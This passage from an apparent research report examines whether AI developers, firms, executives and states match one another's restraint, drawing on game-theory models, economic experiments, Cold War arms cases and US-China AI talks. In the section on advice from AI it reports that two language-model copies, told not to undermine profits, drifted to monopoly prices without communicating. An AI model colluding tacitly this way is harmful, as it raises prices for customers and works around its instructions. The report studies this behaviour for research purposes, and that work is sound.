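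These figures suggest that a modest improvement in monitoring could undermine an agreement to pause on a fixed date, unless the firms had some other reason to keep it. Developers planning such a pause would therefore want fast monitoring in place beforehand. Because the units are abstract, we can't use the figures to decide how often anyone should inspect an AI company.

In their second model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let firms slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. In the cooperative outcome, a firm that is behind develops at full speed while the leader holds back to let it catch up. After that, both advance only as fast as safety research does. Cooperation therefore doesn't always look like matching. During the catch-up, an observer might conclude that the racing firm was exploiting the waiting one, when both were doing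 what the arrangement required. To judge whether a developer is reciprocating, its rivals need to know how advanced it is as well as how fast it is moving.

The leader waits only if its technology isn't too far ahead of safety research. Otherwise, waiting would mean a long period of lost growth while the danger continued, so it prefers to keep its lead. Its choice also depends on what it expects its rival to do after catching up. In one example, where either racing or restraint can last, the leader slows down if it expects the rival to join it in holding back. If it expects the rival to keep racing, it races too, because slowing down for a while would earn it about 1.5% less than racing immediately.

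In this model, faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain because firms that keep pace with it give up less growth. Restraint is also easier when the firms are more patient. Being able to see each other's progress matters mainly when the danger is moderate. If the danger is low enough, the firms won't hold back however open they are, and if it is high enough, they can hold back even when each learns of the other's progress very late.

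Both models have only two firms, and both assume that the firms agree about how dangerous the technology is, which real developers don't.

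## Do groups, firms and executives behave like individual subjects?

Teams contribute about as much as individuals in public goods games, and chief executives may be more cooperative than other people. But when two groups face each other in a prisoner's dilemma, they usually compete more than two individuals would. Firms outside the laboratory copy their rivals' good practices, though this seems to happen mainly when they would lose business by falling behind.

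### Teams in public goods games

The 32 pairs in Morone and Temerario's experiment were students in Bari. Just over a third of the pairs were conditional cooperators, just under a fifth were free riders, 22% had a hump-shaped contribution schedule, and 25% fitted no pattern. No pair matched the others' contributions exactly.

The pairs seem to have matched less than the individual students in Zurich, half of whom were conditional cooperators, but with samples this small the gap could be due to chance. The pairs were also studying economics and marketing, while the Zurich experiment excluded economics students. Free riding was, if anything, rarer among the pairs.

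That is surprising, because teams are more selfish than individuals in most other games economists have studied. In *Teams Punish Less*, Auerswald, Schmidt and colleagues (2013) expected teams to be more selfish in a repeated public goods game too, but found the opposite. In their experiment, 280 students in Mannheim played ten rounds of the four-player game without punishment and ten with it, either alone or in teams of three. Each team member received the team's full earnings, so a token was worth the same to a team member as to someone playing alone.

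| Average per round, in tokens | Individuals | Teams of three |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution without punishment | 7.6 | 9.4 |
| Contribution with punishment | 14.9 | 15.6 |
| Spent on punishing others | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Net earnings with punishment | 24.5 | 27.0 |

The lower spending on punishment is the best supported of these results. The difference in contributions without punishment is significant only at the 10% level, and the study had only ten groups of individuals for comparison.

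If teams do give more, this may be partly because of how they reach decisions. Suppose three people want to give 0, 15 and 15 tokens. Playing alone, they would give 10 on average, but a majority vote would make their team give 15. The effect was probably small in Mannheim, where students had given a median of 10 tokens and an average of 9.3 in an earlier one-round game.

Team members may also have wanted to look good to one another. They reached decisions by typing proposals until enough of them agreed, and their first proposals averaged 12.3 tokens, well above what students had given in the one-round game. A member who made a generous proposal gave up nothing until the team accepted it. Similarly, an executive can argue for more safety work in a meeting without personally giving anything up.

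Kamei and Tabero (2025) ran a larger experiment, reported in *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, in which 336 students in York played 15 rounds, again alone or in teams of three. Teams and individuals contributed similar amounts, and both retaliated against people who punished them, including those who had punished free riders.

Before each decision, team members could chat for a minute, so the experimenters could see how they reasoned. Teams gave more when somebody suggested a high contribution to encourage the other teams (strategic reciprocity), and less when somebody distrusted those teams. People don't always tell teammates their real motives, but the chats show that teams discuss how others will respond.

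### When one group faces another

The evidence from prisoner's dilemmas is less encouraging. Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues (2003), in *Beyond the Group Mind*, reviewed 130 comparisons and found that groups generally competed more with each other than individuals did. The gap was larger when the conflict of interest was severe and when group members decided jointly.

*Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition* (Wildschut and Insko, 2025) reports a more recent experiment with 398 students. Some were told that they would meet another student, and others that their group would meet another group. Group members chose the competitive option 74% of the time and individuals 63%. Group members decided alone and never talked to their teammates, so persuasion within the group can't explain the difference.

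The experiment also varied power, meaning how much a player's choice affected either player's earnings. When power was unequal, the stronger side competed in 80% of cases and the weaker side in 65%, compared with an average of 57% when power was equal. This is a bad sign for the AI industry, where some developers have far more computing power than others, particularly if the smaller ones are waiting for the leaders to go first.

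Psychologists have proposed several reasons why groups compete more than individuals. One is fear, because people trust another group less than another person. Another is greed, which a group may encourage because members can support one another in being selfish, hide behind the group's decision, or tell themselves that they are competing for the others' sake. There may also be a norm that members should put their own group first.

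Some experimenters have tried to separate fear from greed by varying the size of each side. A lone player who faces three people has more to fear than one who faces a single person, while a group of three that faces a lone player has more room for greed. *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* describes earlier prisoner's dilemma results in which both unequal match-ups produced less cooperation than one against one but more than three against three, so both motives seem to matter. In Wildschut and Insko's experiment, however, competition was most closely associated with a wish to earn more than the other side.

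If members competed because they could hide within the group, they should have become more cooperative once they had to answer for their choices. The opposite happened in an experiment by Wildschut, van Horen and Hart (2015), in *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism*. Here is how often people chose to compete:

| | Individuals | Group members |
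|---|---|---|
| Expected to discuss the choice with the people on their side of the room | 14% | 50% |
| Choice stayed private | 17% | 26% |

Group members were much more likely than individuals to believe that the people on their side wanted them to compete, and answering to those people gave them a reason to act on that belief. An AI company's chief executive answers to directors and investors, and may compete harder than she would if the decision were hers alone. If she thought her board and staff wanted restraint, the same pressure might make her more careful, but the experiment did not test this.

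Repetition probably helps explain why teams do so well in public goods games. Wildschut, Pinter and their co-authors found that the gap between groups and individuals was smaller when the opponent was programmed to reciprocate. The blog Healthcare Economist summarises an experiment in which two-person teams played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with no known last round. The teams learned to cooperate faster than individuals did, mainly because they cooperated first in the hope that the other side would follow.

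AI developers also meet one another repeatedly, which should help them cooperate. But they often talk about winning and have a severe conflict of interest, so the experiments with less encouraging results may be just as relevant.

### Executives and employees

Chief executives seem more cooperative than the selfish decision-makers of economics textbooks. *CEOs are better at cooperation*, from the Swedish research organisation SNS, describes a study in China that compared 200 chief executives of medium-sized firms with 200 people of similar background.

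The executives cooperated more than the comparison group in a prisoner's dilemma and were less aggressive in two other games of conflict. Their choices would earn them 11% to 44% more on average. They also expected more cooperation from others, which may be why they cooperated more.

In Fehr and List (2004), *Trust and Trustworthiness Among CEOs*, one player sent money to another, who decided how much to send back. Chief executives sent and returned more than students did. In one version, the sender could also threaten to fine a partner who returned too little. Partners returned less when threatened, and returned the most when the sender could have threatened a fine but didn't. Even so, only 40% of the executives and 20% of the students chose not to threaten a fine.

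These results suggest that experiments with students may understate how cooperative business people are. In a public goods game that compared students with temporary and permanent workers, the students also gave less. But the executives in these experiments were playing for their own money, with no board to satisfy, and running a medium-sized Chinese firm is very different from running a company that hopes to build superhuman AI.

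A company's internal incentives may also work against cooperative people. In *Cooperation in a Company*, Deversi, Kocher and Schwieren (2020) had 910 employees of a large software company play a modified public goods game, then compared their choices with company records. Most employees were fairly cooperative, and many matched others' contributions. Between 2016 and 2018, the cooperative employees received annual pay rises 29% smaller than those of their more selfish colleagues, although they received 51% more messages of recognition from co-workers.

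This is only a correlation, and the people who got larger raises may have been better at their jobs. But if higher pay leads to promotion, the people who decide how much a company spends on safety may be less cooperative than its average employee. Cooperation within a company also may not extend to its rivals, since someone who works late to help a colleague may be doing so to beat a competitor.

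### How many sellers can cooperate?

Economists have studied cooperation between firms mostly in market experiments, with students as the sellers. The sellers cooperate by producing less to keep the price high. This hurts customers, whereas cooperation on AI safety would help the public, but sellers and AI developers face a similar temptation to free ride.

Suppose that production costs nothing and the price is 100 minus the total number of units that all the sellers produce. Together they earn the most by producing 50 units. Each seller could then earn more by producing extra while the others held back:

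| Sellers | Price if all cooperate | Price if each maximises its own profit | One-round gain from breaking ranks | Chance of another round needed for cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 33 | 13% | 0.53 |
| 3 | 50 | 25 | 33% | 0.57 |
| 4 | 50 | 20 | 56% | 0.61 |
| 5 | 50 | 17 | 80% | 0.64 |

The last column is based on the assumption that sellers permanently stop cooperating once any one of them defects. By this measure, cooperation is only slightly harder to sustain among four sellers than between two.

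The number of sellers matters much more. *Two are few and four are many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2004) found some cooperation between two sellers. Three sellers tended to produce about as much as they would if each maximised its own profit. Markets with four or five sellers were never cooperative, and some were so competitive that the price fell close to cost. *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr, 2018), which reviewed earlier experiments and reported two new ones, found that cooperation declined from two sellers to three and again from three to four.

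Each additional seller is one more who might not cooperate, and that doubt alone can be enough to stop the others from cooperating. In prisoner's dilemmas with several players, cooperation fell as groups grew, even when the experimenters kept it equally easy to sustain in theory. Cooperation was also much lower when players could choose any level of cooperation instead of only whether to cooperate. There are more than three leading AI developers, and each can reduce its safety effort a little at a time, so both findings are discouraging for cooperation on safety.

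Talking greatly helps people cooperate. In *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*, Fonseca and Normann (2012) found that sellers earned more when they could communicate, however many of them there were, and that they kept cooperating after the experimenters stopped the conversation. This is why competition authorities are suspicious when rivals talk, and why talks about safety could be valuable.

The information sellers see also affects how they compete. In the market with four sellers, if each produces 20 units, the price is 20 and each earns 400. If one of them raises her output to 25, the price falls to 15. She then earns 375, less than before, but the other three earn only 300. Anyone who looks only at the ranking of earnings will conclude that producing 25 is the best strategy. If the other three copy her, the price falls to zero and nobody earns anything.

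Huck, Normann and Oechssler tested this in an earlier experiment, *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly* (1999). Markets became more competitive when sellers learned more about one another's output and profits, because some of them copied whoever was doing best. Learning more about demand and costs helped sellers work out what was in their own interest, and made markets less competitive. The pattern resembles Fiala and Suetens's finding that people contribute less when they see what everyone earned.

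AI developers could make the same mistake. If a company rushes out a model and gains on its rivals, the rivals may copy it even if the rush left every company worse off, including the one that rushed. Better information about the risks might do more to prevent this than better information about who is ahead.

### Do firms follow one another outside the laboratory?

Firms in the same industry often adopt similar practices, but a new law, a scandal or a change in public opinion could be the common cause.

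Cao, Liang and Zhan (2019), in *Peer Effects of Corporate Social Responsibility*, used close shareholder votes to separate the influence of competitors from common causes. The votes were on proposals that a company do more for the environment or for society. A company where such a proposal gets 51% is probably much like one where it gets 49%, so whether a proposal passes in a close vote is nearly random. If the company's competitors later behave differently depending on the result, a common cause is an unlikely explanation.

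After a proposal narrowly passed and the company acted on it, rival firms adopted similar practices. Rivals that would have found it hard to catch up also lost stock market value around the time of the vote. Cao and colleagues conclude that firms were responding to a competitive threat.

This is good evidence that one firm's conduct can change another's, but not that firms share burdens fairly. Firms appear to match practices that customers or investors reward, and the equivalent for AI developers is safety effort with a high private return. Close votes are also a special case, and a rival can adopt a similar policy while spending less on it.

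The chemical industry is a harder test. In the late 1980s, a few years after the gas leak at Bhopal killed thousands of people, the main American trade association introduced Responsible Care, a set of codes on safety and pollution that its members had to adopt. Every company would gain if the industry's reputation improved, but each could save money by leaving the work to the others. In the early years, no outside auditors checked members' compliance, and the association had no explicit penalties for those that fell short.

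King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and by some estimates they improved more slowly. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were also more likely to join, perhaps because they had the most to gain from the programme's good reputation. A voluntary safety pledge for AI could similarly attract the developers with the weakest safety practices.

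Later work suggests that the failure was only partial. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that members' plants released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants owned by non-members. But *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, by the same economists, found that the programme reduced accidents by about 70%.

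The difference makes sense if companies consider who benefits. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and may kill its workers, while much of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. A programme without penalties can help companies do what is already partly in their interest, such as sharing ways to prevent accidents, but still fail to make them bear costs for other people's benefit. A similar programme for AI might therefore do more to prevent ordinary product failures than to get companies to delay a profitable model.

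### Advice from AI

Many company decisions now involve advice from AI, and even the possibility of such advice can affect cooperation. In *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) recruited 241 people in Germany to play a public goods game once. They told some participants that nobody in the group was allowed to use AI, and told others that they could not use it themselves but that some of the other group members might.

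| | Nobody may use AI | Others may use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution (of 20 tokens) | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| Conditional cooperators | 73% | 80% |
| Free riders | 12% | 13% |
| Contribution they expected from others | 7.8 | 7.3 |
| Contribution they thought others would consider appropriate | 8.6 | 6.6 |

Contributions were 22% lower when others might use AI. The evidence is not strong, since the difference is significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.042). The mix of types hardly differed, but people's contribution schedules were flatter, and for each extra token the others contributed, they added about 0.14 tokens less than people in groups without AI.

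The clearest change was in what participants thought others would regard as appropriate. They also felt less close to group members who might be using AI, but they did not expect the others to give much less. They played only one round, so they could not find out whether those group members behaved differently.

Their uncertainty was reasonable, because the advice depends heavily on which model a person asks. Atella-Suri and Kube gave the same decision to two fast, lightweight models 100 times each. ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended contributing nothing in 95 cases, while Gemini 3 Fast recommended contributing nothing in 43 and the full 20 tokens in 54.

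Some of the advice was bad even for a selfish player. In a second game, each hour of effort cost a player one coin, and everyone received 1.6 coins for each hour put in by whoever worked least. If the other three all put in 20 hours, a player who does the same ends with 32 coins, and one who does nothing ends with 20. Yet when asked how to respond to each possible effort level, ChatGPT recommended zero hours at every level in 53% of cases. Gemini always recommended matching the lowest effort among the others.

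Models also differ when they play for themselves. Li and Shirado (2025) found in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* that OpenAI's GPT-4o shared its points in 96% of public goods games, while o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, did so in 20%. Chen, Hansen and Lu describe GPT-4o in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* as highly cooperative in two-player games but strikingly insensitive to the payoffs. In a simulated market, two copies instructed not to undermine profits drifted to monopoly prices without communicating. Newer models have replaced all of these, so these results are weak evidence of what an AI company's own systems would advise today.

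## Do states match one another's restraint?

States sometimes match one another's restraint, but mostly when it requires them to give up little or they wanted it anyway. In 1991 the Soviet Union answered American nuclear withdrawals within eight days. But a few years earlier, the United States kept testing nuclear weapons throughout a 19-month Soviet testing halt. China and the United States have agreed to talk about AI, which is much easier than slowing its development.

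### Taking the first step

Players who only copy each other can't end a conflict, because once both have defected, each has a reason to defect again. In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that the nuclear powers break this cycle with a strategy he called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. One side announces a conciliatory step, carries it out without waiting for a bargain, and invites the other side to respond. It takes larger risks only as the other side reciprocates. According to the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today*, Osgood wanted each step to be small and reversible enough not to endanger the country taking it.

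The psychologist Svenn Lindskold tested the idea in prisoner's dilemmas of 30 rounds against a programmed opponent. In Lindskold and Collins (1978), *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, 32 groups and 32 individuals each faced one of four strategies. The GRIT opponent stated its general intention, announced its choices truthfully, and retaliated to some extent when exploited. Of the other three, one made deceitful announcements, another silently copied the subject's last move, and the third cooperated half the time. GRIT produced the most cooperation from both groups and individuals. All four opponents cooperated every time in the last ten rounds, and GRIT's advantage disappeared late in that period.

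Silent copying therefore did worse than a related strategy that included announcements, but the two strategies differed in several ways. Lindskold and Finch (1981), in *Styles of Announcing Conciliation*, isolated the effect of the announcement's wording. After ten rounds, some of their 48 subjects received a note that said, in effect, "If you cooperate, I will". Others received one saying that the opponent would cooperate because that would earn both players the most. Both notes helped, but the unconditional one helped more, especially when the opponent then cooperated every time.

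This is awkward for governments and companies that offer to slow down only if their rivals do. A conditional offer protects whoever makes it, but it leaves the other side to move first and may not seem serious.

Moving first is risky because the rival can see the concession and exploit it. Lindskold (1979), in *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction*, had 96 subjects choose before, after or at the same time as the opponent. GRIT raised cooperation in all three cases, even when subjects already knew that the opponent had cooperated. In this study, the advantage lasted through the final ten rounds. However, the programmed opponent had nothing to lose, and a subject who exploited it could not eliminate it from the game. In the AI race experiment, a player who was always careful could lose the whole prize to a slightly less careful rival.

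### Forty years of three-way rivalry

The Cold War provides a long record of how rivals responded to each other outside the laboratory. In *Three-Way Street* (1990), Goldstein and Freeman used three collections of recorded events, which score how cooperative or hostile each act was, to study relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China from 1948 onwards. Their method, vector autoregression, estimates how a country's behaviour depends on everybody's earlier behaviour. A simplified version looks like this:

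*US behaviour towards the USSR now = a × the same behaviour earlier + b × earlier Soviet behaviour towards the US + c × earlier behaviour involving China*

A positive *b* is evidence of reciprocity. A positive *a* means that Washington tends to keep doing what it was already doing, which political scientists attribute to bureaucratic routine. Without *a* in the equation, two governments that were each following their own friendly or hostile routine could appear to be reciprocating.

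In *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations* (1991), Goldstein and Freeman found reciprocity among all three powers, with each country's behaviour a fairly stable mix of routine and reciprocity. They describe relations as improving by two steps forward and one step back. Their analysis improved on other studies of great powers, which they criticised for measurement errors and for mostly leaving out China.

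This is good evidence that great powers respond to each other, but weaker evidence that they match each other's restraint. The coefficient *b* would be positive for a country that answered threats with threats and friendly speeches with friendly speeches but never gave up a weapon. A common cause, such as a war elsewhere that alarmed both governments, could also produce part of the pattern. Individual cases show more clearly what a government gave up and why.

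### The test halt that Washington did not match

In July 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced that his country would stop testing nuclear weapons from 6 August until the end of the year, and for longer if the United States stopped too. He extended the halt repeatedly. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026) reports that the United States carried out more than 20 tests during the 19 months the halt lasted. The Soviet Union ended its halt after an American test in February 1987.

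American officials said they distrusted a testing halt they could not verify. They remembered that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had begun a moratorium in 1958 and abruptly resumed testing three years later. President Reagan instead invited Soviet experts to measure an American test.

Verification can't have been the whole reason the United States didn't join the halt. Gorbachev offered to open Soviet test sites to inspectors if it did, and the White House refused to link inspections to a halt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Offer to Open Test Sites*. When Gorbachev extended the halt in August 1986, a State Department spokesman said that a moratorium was not in America's security interests, as the newspaper's *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* reports. The United States was building new nuclear weapons and wanted to test them. Reagan also told reporters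 that the Soviets had finished their own tests, so a mutual halt would keep America from catching up.

The halt may still have had a delayed effect. American and Soviet experts began meeting about test limits in July 1986, the two countries measured each other's tests in 1988, and they ratified two older treaties on testing in 1990. Some historians think that Gorbachev's persistence reduced Western distrust. But relations were also improving for other reasons, and nobody can say how much later these agreements would have come without the halt.

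### The withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove short-range nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, and take its bombers off alert. He said he would do this whatever the Soviet Union did, but invited it to take similar steps. On 5 October the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced comparable steps and some additional ones. Bush and the new Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, each announced further cuts in January 1992.

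The cuts were large. Koch, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, writes that the American stockpile halved between 1990 and 1994. NTI, a nuclear security nonprofit, estimates that the two sides withdrew perhaps 17,000 short-range weapons from service. Neither side had a legal obligation to make these cuts or a way to verify the other's.

| | Soviet test halt, 1985–87 | Withdrawals of 1991 |
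|---|---|---|
| Relations | Mistrustful but improving | Close |
| The responding country's weapons programme | American build-up under way | Soviet build-up complete |
| Own reasons to match | Few | Large savings in an economic crisis |
| Warning before the public announcement | A letter the day before | A briefing and a telephone call the same day |
| Verification | Soviet inspections on offer if the US joined | None |
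| Response | More than 20 American tests | Similar cuts after eight days |

Trust probably mattered a great deal. In 1991 the two governments had just signed a major arms treaty and had cooperated against Iraq. Gorbachev had also known Bush for years, whereas in 1985 he was almost a stranger to Reagan's officials. Better verification clearly didn't make the difference, since the withdrawals had less of it. Longer notice didn't either, although Bush's personal call may have helped.

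Self-interest changed just as much. Bush wanted to save money and to get Soviet warheads into safer storage after a coup attempt in August, and the American navy was already interested in removing some of its nuclear missiles. A Soviet official estimated that Gorbachev's measures would save 11 billion roubles. In terms of the public goods game, each side had a high private return from cutting its arsenal. Each may have made cuts partly because the other did, but either might have made many of the same cuts alone.

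A few years later, the United States responded differently to the same request to halt nuclear testing. Gorbachev's reply to Bush included a new one-year halt to testing. According to an account that Bidgood and Revill cite, this prompted members of both American parties to introduce a bill to halt tests. The law took effect in October 1992, and the United States has not resumed testing. By then the arms build-up was over, so the United States gave up much less by matching the halt than it would have in 1985.

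Leaders also have some discretion. In *Following START*, Fuhrmann and Early compare several explanations of the 1991 withdrawals and conclude that a full account must include Bush's personal willingness to take risks. A more cautious president facing the same Soviet Union might have waited for a treaty.

### Cheap steps and convincing ones

The two cases show a tension in Osgood's advice. A small, reversible step is safe to take, but a rival may distrust it because it can be reversed, as Reagan's officials distrusted the test halt. Bidgood and Revill recommend that a state seeking a response take steps that require sacrifice and are hard to reverse. Bidgood (2021), in *Just GRIT and Bear It*, credits both Kennedy and Bush with using GRIT successfully, but notes another scholar's warning that success with small steps does not guarantee trustworthiness when the stakes rise.

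An AI slowdown would be closer to the test halt than to the withdrawals because it would be easier to reverse. A government could let a paused training run resume in an afternoon, but it couldn't easily rebuild thousands of dismantled warheads in secret. Bidgood and Revill also think a state is more likely to respond to the other side's restraint once both build-ups have levelled off, and AI development is nowhere near levelling off. These are reasonable hypotheses rather than rules, because Bidgood and Revill studied only three cases, all American or Soviet.

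Their third case shows that a state can appear to match another's restraint without doing so. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, which his advisers considered of little military use. The Soviet Union eventually supported a treaty banning them, and both countries signed it in 1972. On paper, this was one of the most complete examples of reciprocal disarmament in the Cold War, but the Soviet Union then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme.

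### Do voters and officials insist on reciprocity?

A government might want to match a rival's restraint but fear that its voters would object to going first. Climate policy is the best-studied example. Tingley and Tomz (2014), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, surveyed people in the United States and 25 other countries. They found little enthusiasm for cutting fossil fuel use only if other countries did the same. People were more willing to punish polluting countries with economic sanctions or public criticism, especially when those countries had broken a treaty.

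Later survey experiments in China and the United States had similar results. Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer (2019) concluded that "commitment failures are unlikely to undermine public support for the Paris agreement". Survey respondents therefore seem less strict about reciprocity than laboratory subjects, perhaps because, unlike those subjects, they have no money of their own at stake.

Officials may be stricter than the general public about unequal deals. In *The role of self-interest in elite bargaining*, LeVeck and colleagues (2014) had 102 experienced policy and business leaders play an ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide some money, and neither gets anything if the other refuses. The leaders were more likely than students or the general public to refuse a low offer. If negotiators behave the same way, they might reject an AI agreement that would benefit their country because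 it would benefit the other side much more.

Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) argue in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* that free riding between countries explains much less of climate policy than economists assume. Governments have adopted climate policies regardless of what other countries did, and whether or not a treaty restrained free riders. They see the main conflict as one within each country, between those who would gain from a policy and those who would lose. If they are right, fear of free riding may more often serve as an excuse for inaction than cause it.

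Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) replied that the theory of collective action does not make the predictions that this evidence is supposed to refute. An example supports them. Suppose that avoiding a tonne of emissions prevents €100 of damage worldwide, €15 of it in one country. If that country's government were selfish, it would adopt every measure that costs less than €15 a tonne and none that costs more, whatever other governments did. It would not appear to respond to other governments' choices, yet it would reject the measures that cost between €15 and €100 a tonne, even though they would do more good than they cost.

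So unconditional action does not rule out free riding, but Aklin and Mildenberger are right that it is poor evidence of reciprocity. Their argument also applies to claims about China in the American debate over AI. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out that companies such as OpenAI have cited the race with China when opposing regulations, including rules on copyrighted material. A company could make that argument sincerely, but it would have a commercial reason to make it even if China were making no progress in AI.

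Attitudes to climate policy may be a poor guide to attitudes to slowing AI without other countries doing the same. A country that cuts emissions alone loses some money, but many supporters of racing to develop AI think that a country that slows down alone could lose its independence.

### The case for racing and the case against

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum criticize the argument for racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the best humans at every mental task. They say the argument rests on four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else, domination by a rival would be terrible, and the rival is racing or soon will be.

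Supporters add that better AI would bring large benefits sooner, and that safety researchers need advanced systems to study. They also expect AI to speed up AI research, so that even a short delay could decide the outcome. If all this is right, each country faces a prisoner's dilemma.

The left half of the next table uses the payoffs that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give for this view, in which only the order of the numbers matters. For illustration, the right half also assumes that racing creates a risk of catastrophe, which lowers each country's payoff by 1.5 points if one country races and by 3 points if both do.

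| A country's choice | No shared risk, rival holds back | No shared risk, rival races | Shared risk, rival holds back | Shared risk, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 | 3 | −1.5 |
| Race | 4 | 2 | 2.5 | −1 |

On the left, racing is better whatever the rival does, so a selfish country would never match restraint in a single round. On the right, holding back is better if the rival holds back and racing is better if the rival races, so a selfish country would match its rival. It would hold back if it thought the rival was at least 50% likely to do so.

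Much of the dispute is therefore about the size of the shared risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it is large. They list loss of control of AI, its deliberate misuse, wars to stop a rival from getting AGI, and the gradual breakdown of institutions that can't adapt fast enough. They also doubt that the winner of a race could dominate the losers. They concede that racing may be justified against a rival that is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible, especially since a country's behaviour influences its rival's.

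This last point is the most important part of their case and also the weakest. The Cold War record supports the claim that great powers influence one another, but the unmatched test halt shows how long a country may have to wait for a rival to respond. Still, someone who accepts that there is a substantial shared risk should at least want to find out whether the rival would respond, and the argument for racing gives no reason to assume it never would.

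### What the American lead changes

A country with a lead can slow down for a time to see whether its rival does the same, without falling behind. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead and halves its pace for a year while China continues at full speed. American developers make six months' worth of progress and Chinese developers make twelve, so the United States ends the year two months ahead. These figures are only illustrative, and the lead would not last if China stole the more advanced technology.

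By the same arithmetic, China has little reason to match this restraint. If it also halves its pace, it remains eight months behind in the technology, but if it carries on, it closes most of the gap. Reagan likewise objected to the test halt because he believed it would freeze a Soviet advantage. Although a lead makes restraint easier for the leader, the follower might need something in return for matching it, such as access to safety research or a promise about how the leader will use its AI.

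Gordon Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, doubts that China would join a slowdown. He thinks that the American lead comes mainly from better access to computing power, that China is determined to match that access, and that its interest in safeguards is largely an attempt to reduce the lead. Washington was similarly suspicious of Gorbachev's motives in 1985. That suspicion was partly justified, since a Soviet document from 1986 discusses how test limits could hold back American weapons, but a proposal can serve a country's interests and still be sincere.

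Secret breaches would also be harder to detect than in the Cold War. Goldstein quotes Anthropic's warning that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that a developer could take the lead by secretly continuing to train.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) supports slowing down but rejects a pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. The controls could preserve the lead that allows the United States to slow down without being overtaken. But by keeping them, the United States would also signal to China that it intends to stay ahead, which is not the kind of tension-reducing signal Osgood had in mind. To coordinate while keeping the controls, the American government would have to persuade China that agreeing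 to slow down would not leave it permanently in second place.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Official Chinese statements are more favourable to cooperation than the argument for racing suggests. At the Washington summit in September 2026, President Xi Jinping said that AI must develop under human control, while President Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that it threatens humanity, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). Statements like Xi's are easy to make, and they don't show that China would accept a slower pace. But they make it harder to claim to know that China would refuse, when the United States has not offered to slow down either.

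Earlier agreements were narrow. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes a meeting on AI between the American and Chinese governments in Geneva in May 2024. That November, their leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This commitment was reciprocal but probably easy to make, because neither government has much to gain from handing that decision to a machine.

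The September summit added a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. The two governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs but that some experts still considered such steps important. On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that the American treasury secretary had announced that the dialogue had begun.

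None of this restrains either country's AI development. A hotline benefits both sides and requires them to give up almost nothing, so agreeing to one is little evidence of how either would respond if the other gave up something significant. A hotline could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for instance if an AI system in one country attacked computers in the other without the first country's government knowing.

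Joint work on verification would be a more useful next step, and Bucknall and colleagues consider it one of the safer areas for rivals to work on together. Other kinds of safety research might reveal secrets or help the rival build more capable systems. The United States set a precedent in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It needed nothing in return, because a safer Soviet arsenal made Americans safer too.

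## Have AI companies matched one another's safety effort so far?

AI companies have copied one another's safety announcements quickly, but they have been slower to copy the practices behind them and have sometimes adopted weaker versions. There is no clear public example of a company slowing its development because a rival did. The record is much harder to interpret than an experiment, where the experimenter can change one player's contribution and hold everything else constant. AI companies made many of their recent commitments during a few months when accidents, an election and the White House were all pushing them in the same direction.

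### What companies say they would do

Laboratory subjects fill in a table showing how much they would contribute at each level of contribution by others. AI companies have said what they would do in only a few such cases, mostly ones where rivals did less on safety.

OpenAI's April 2025 policy on severe risks allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the decision, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind made a broader reservation in its February 2025 framework, writing that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

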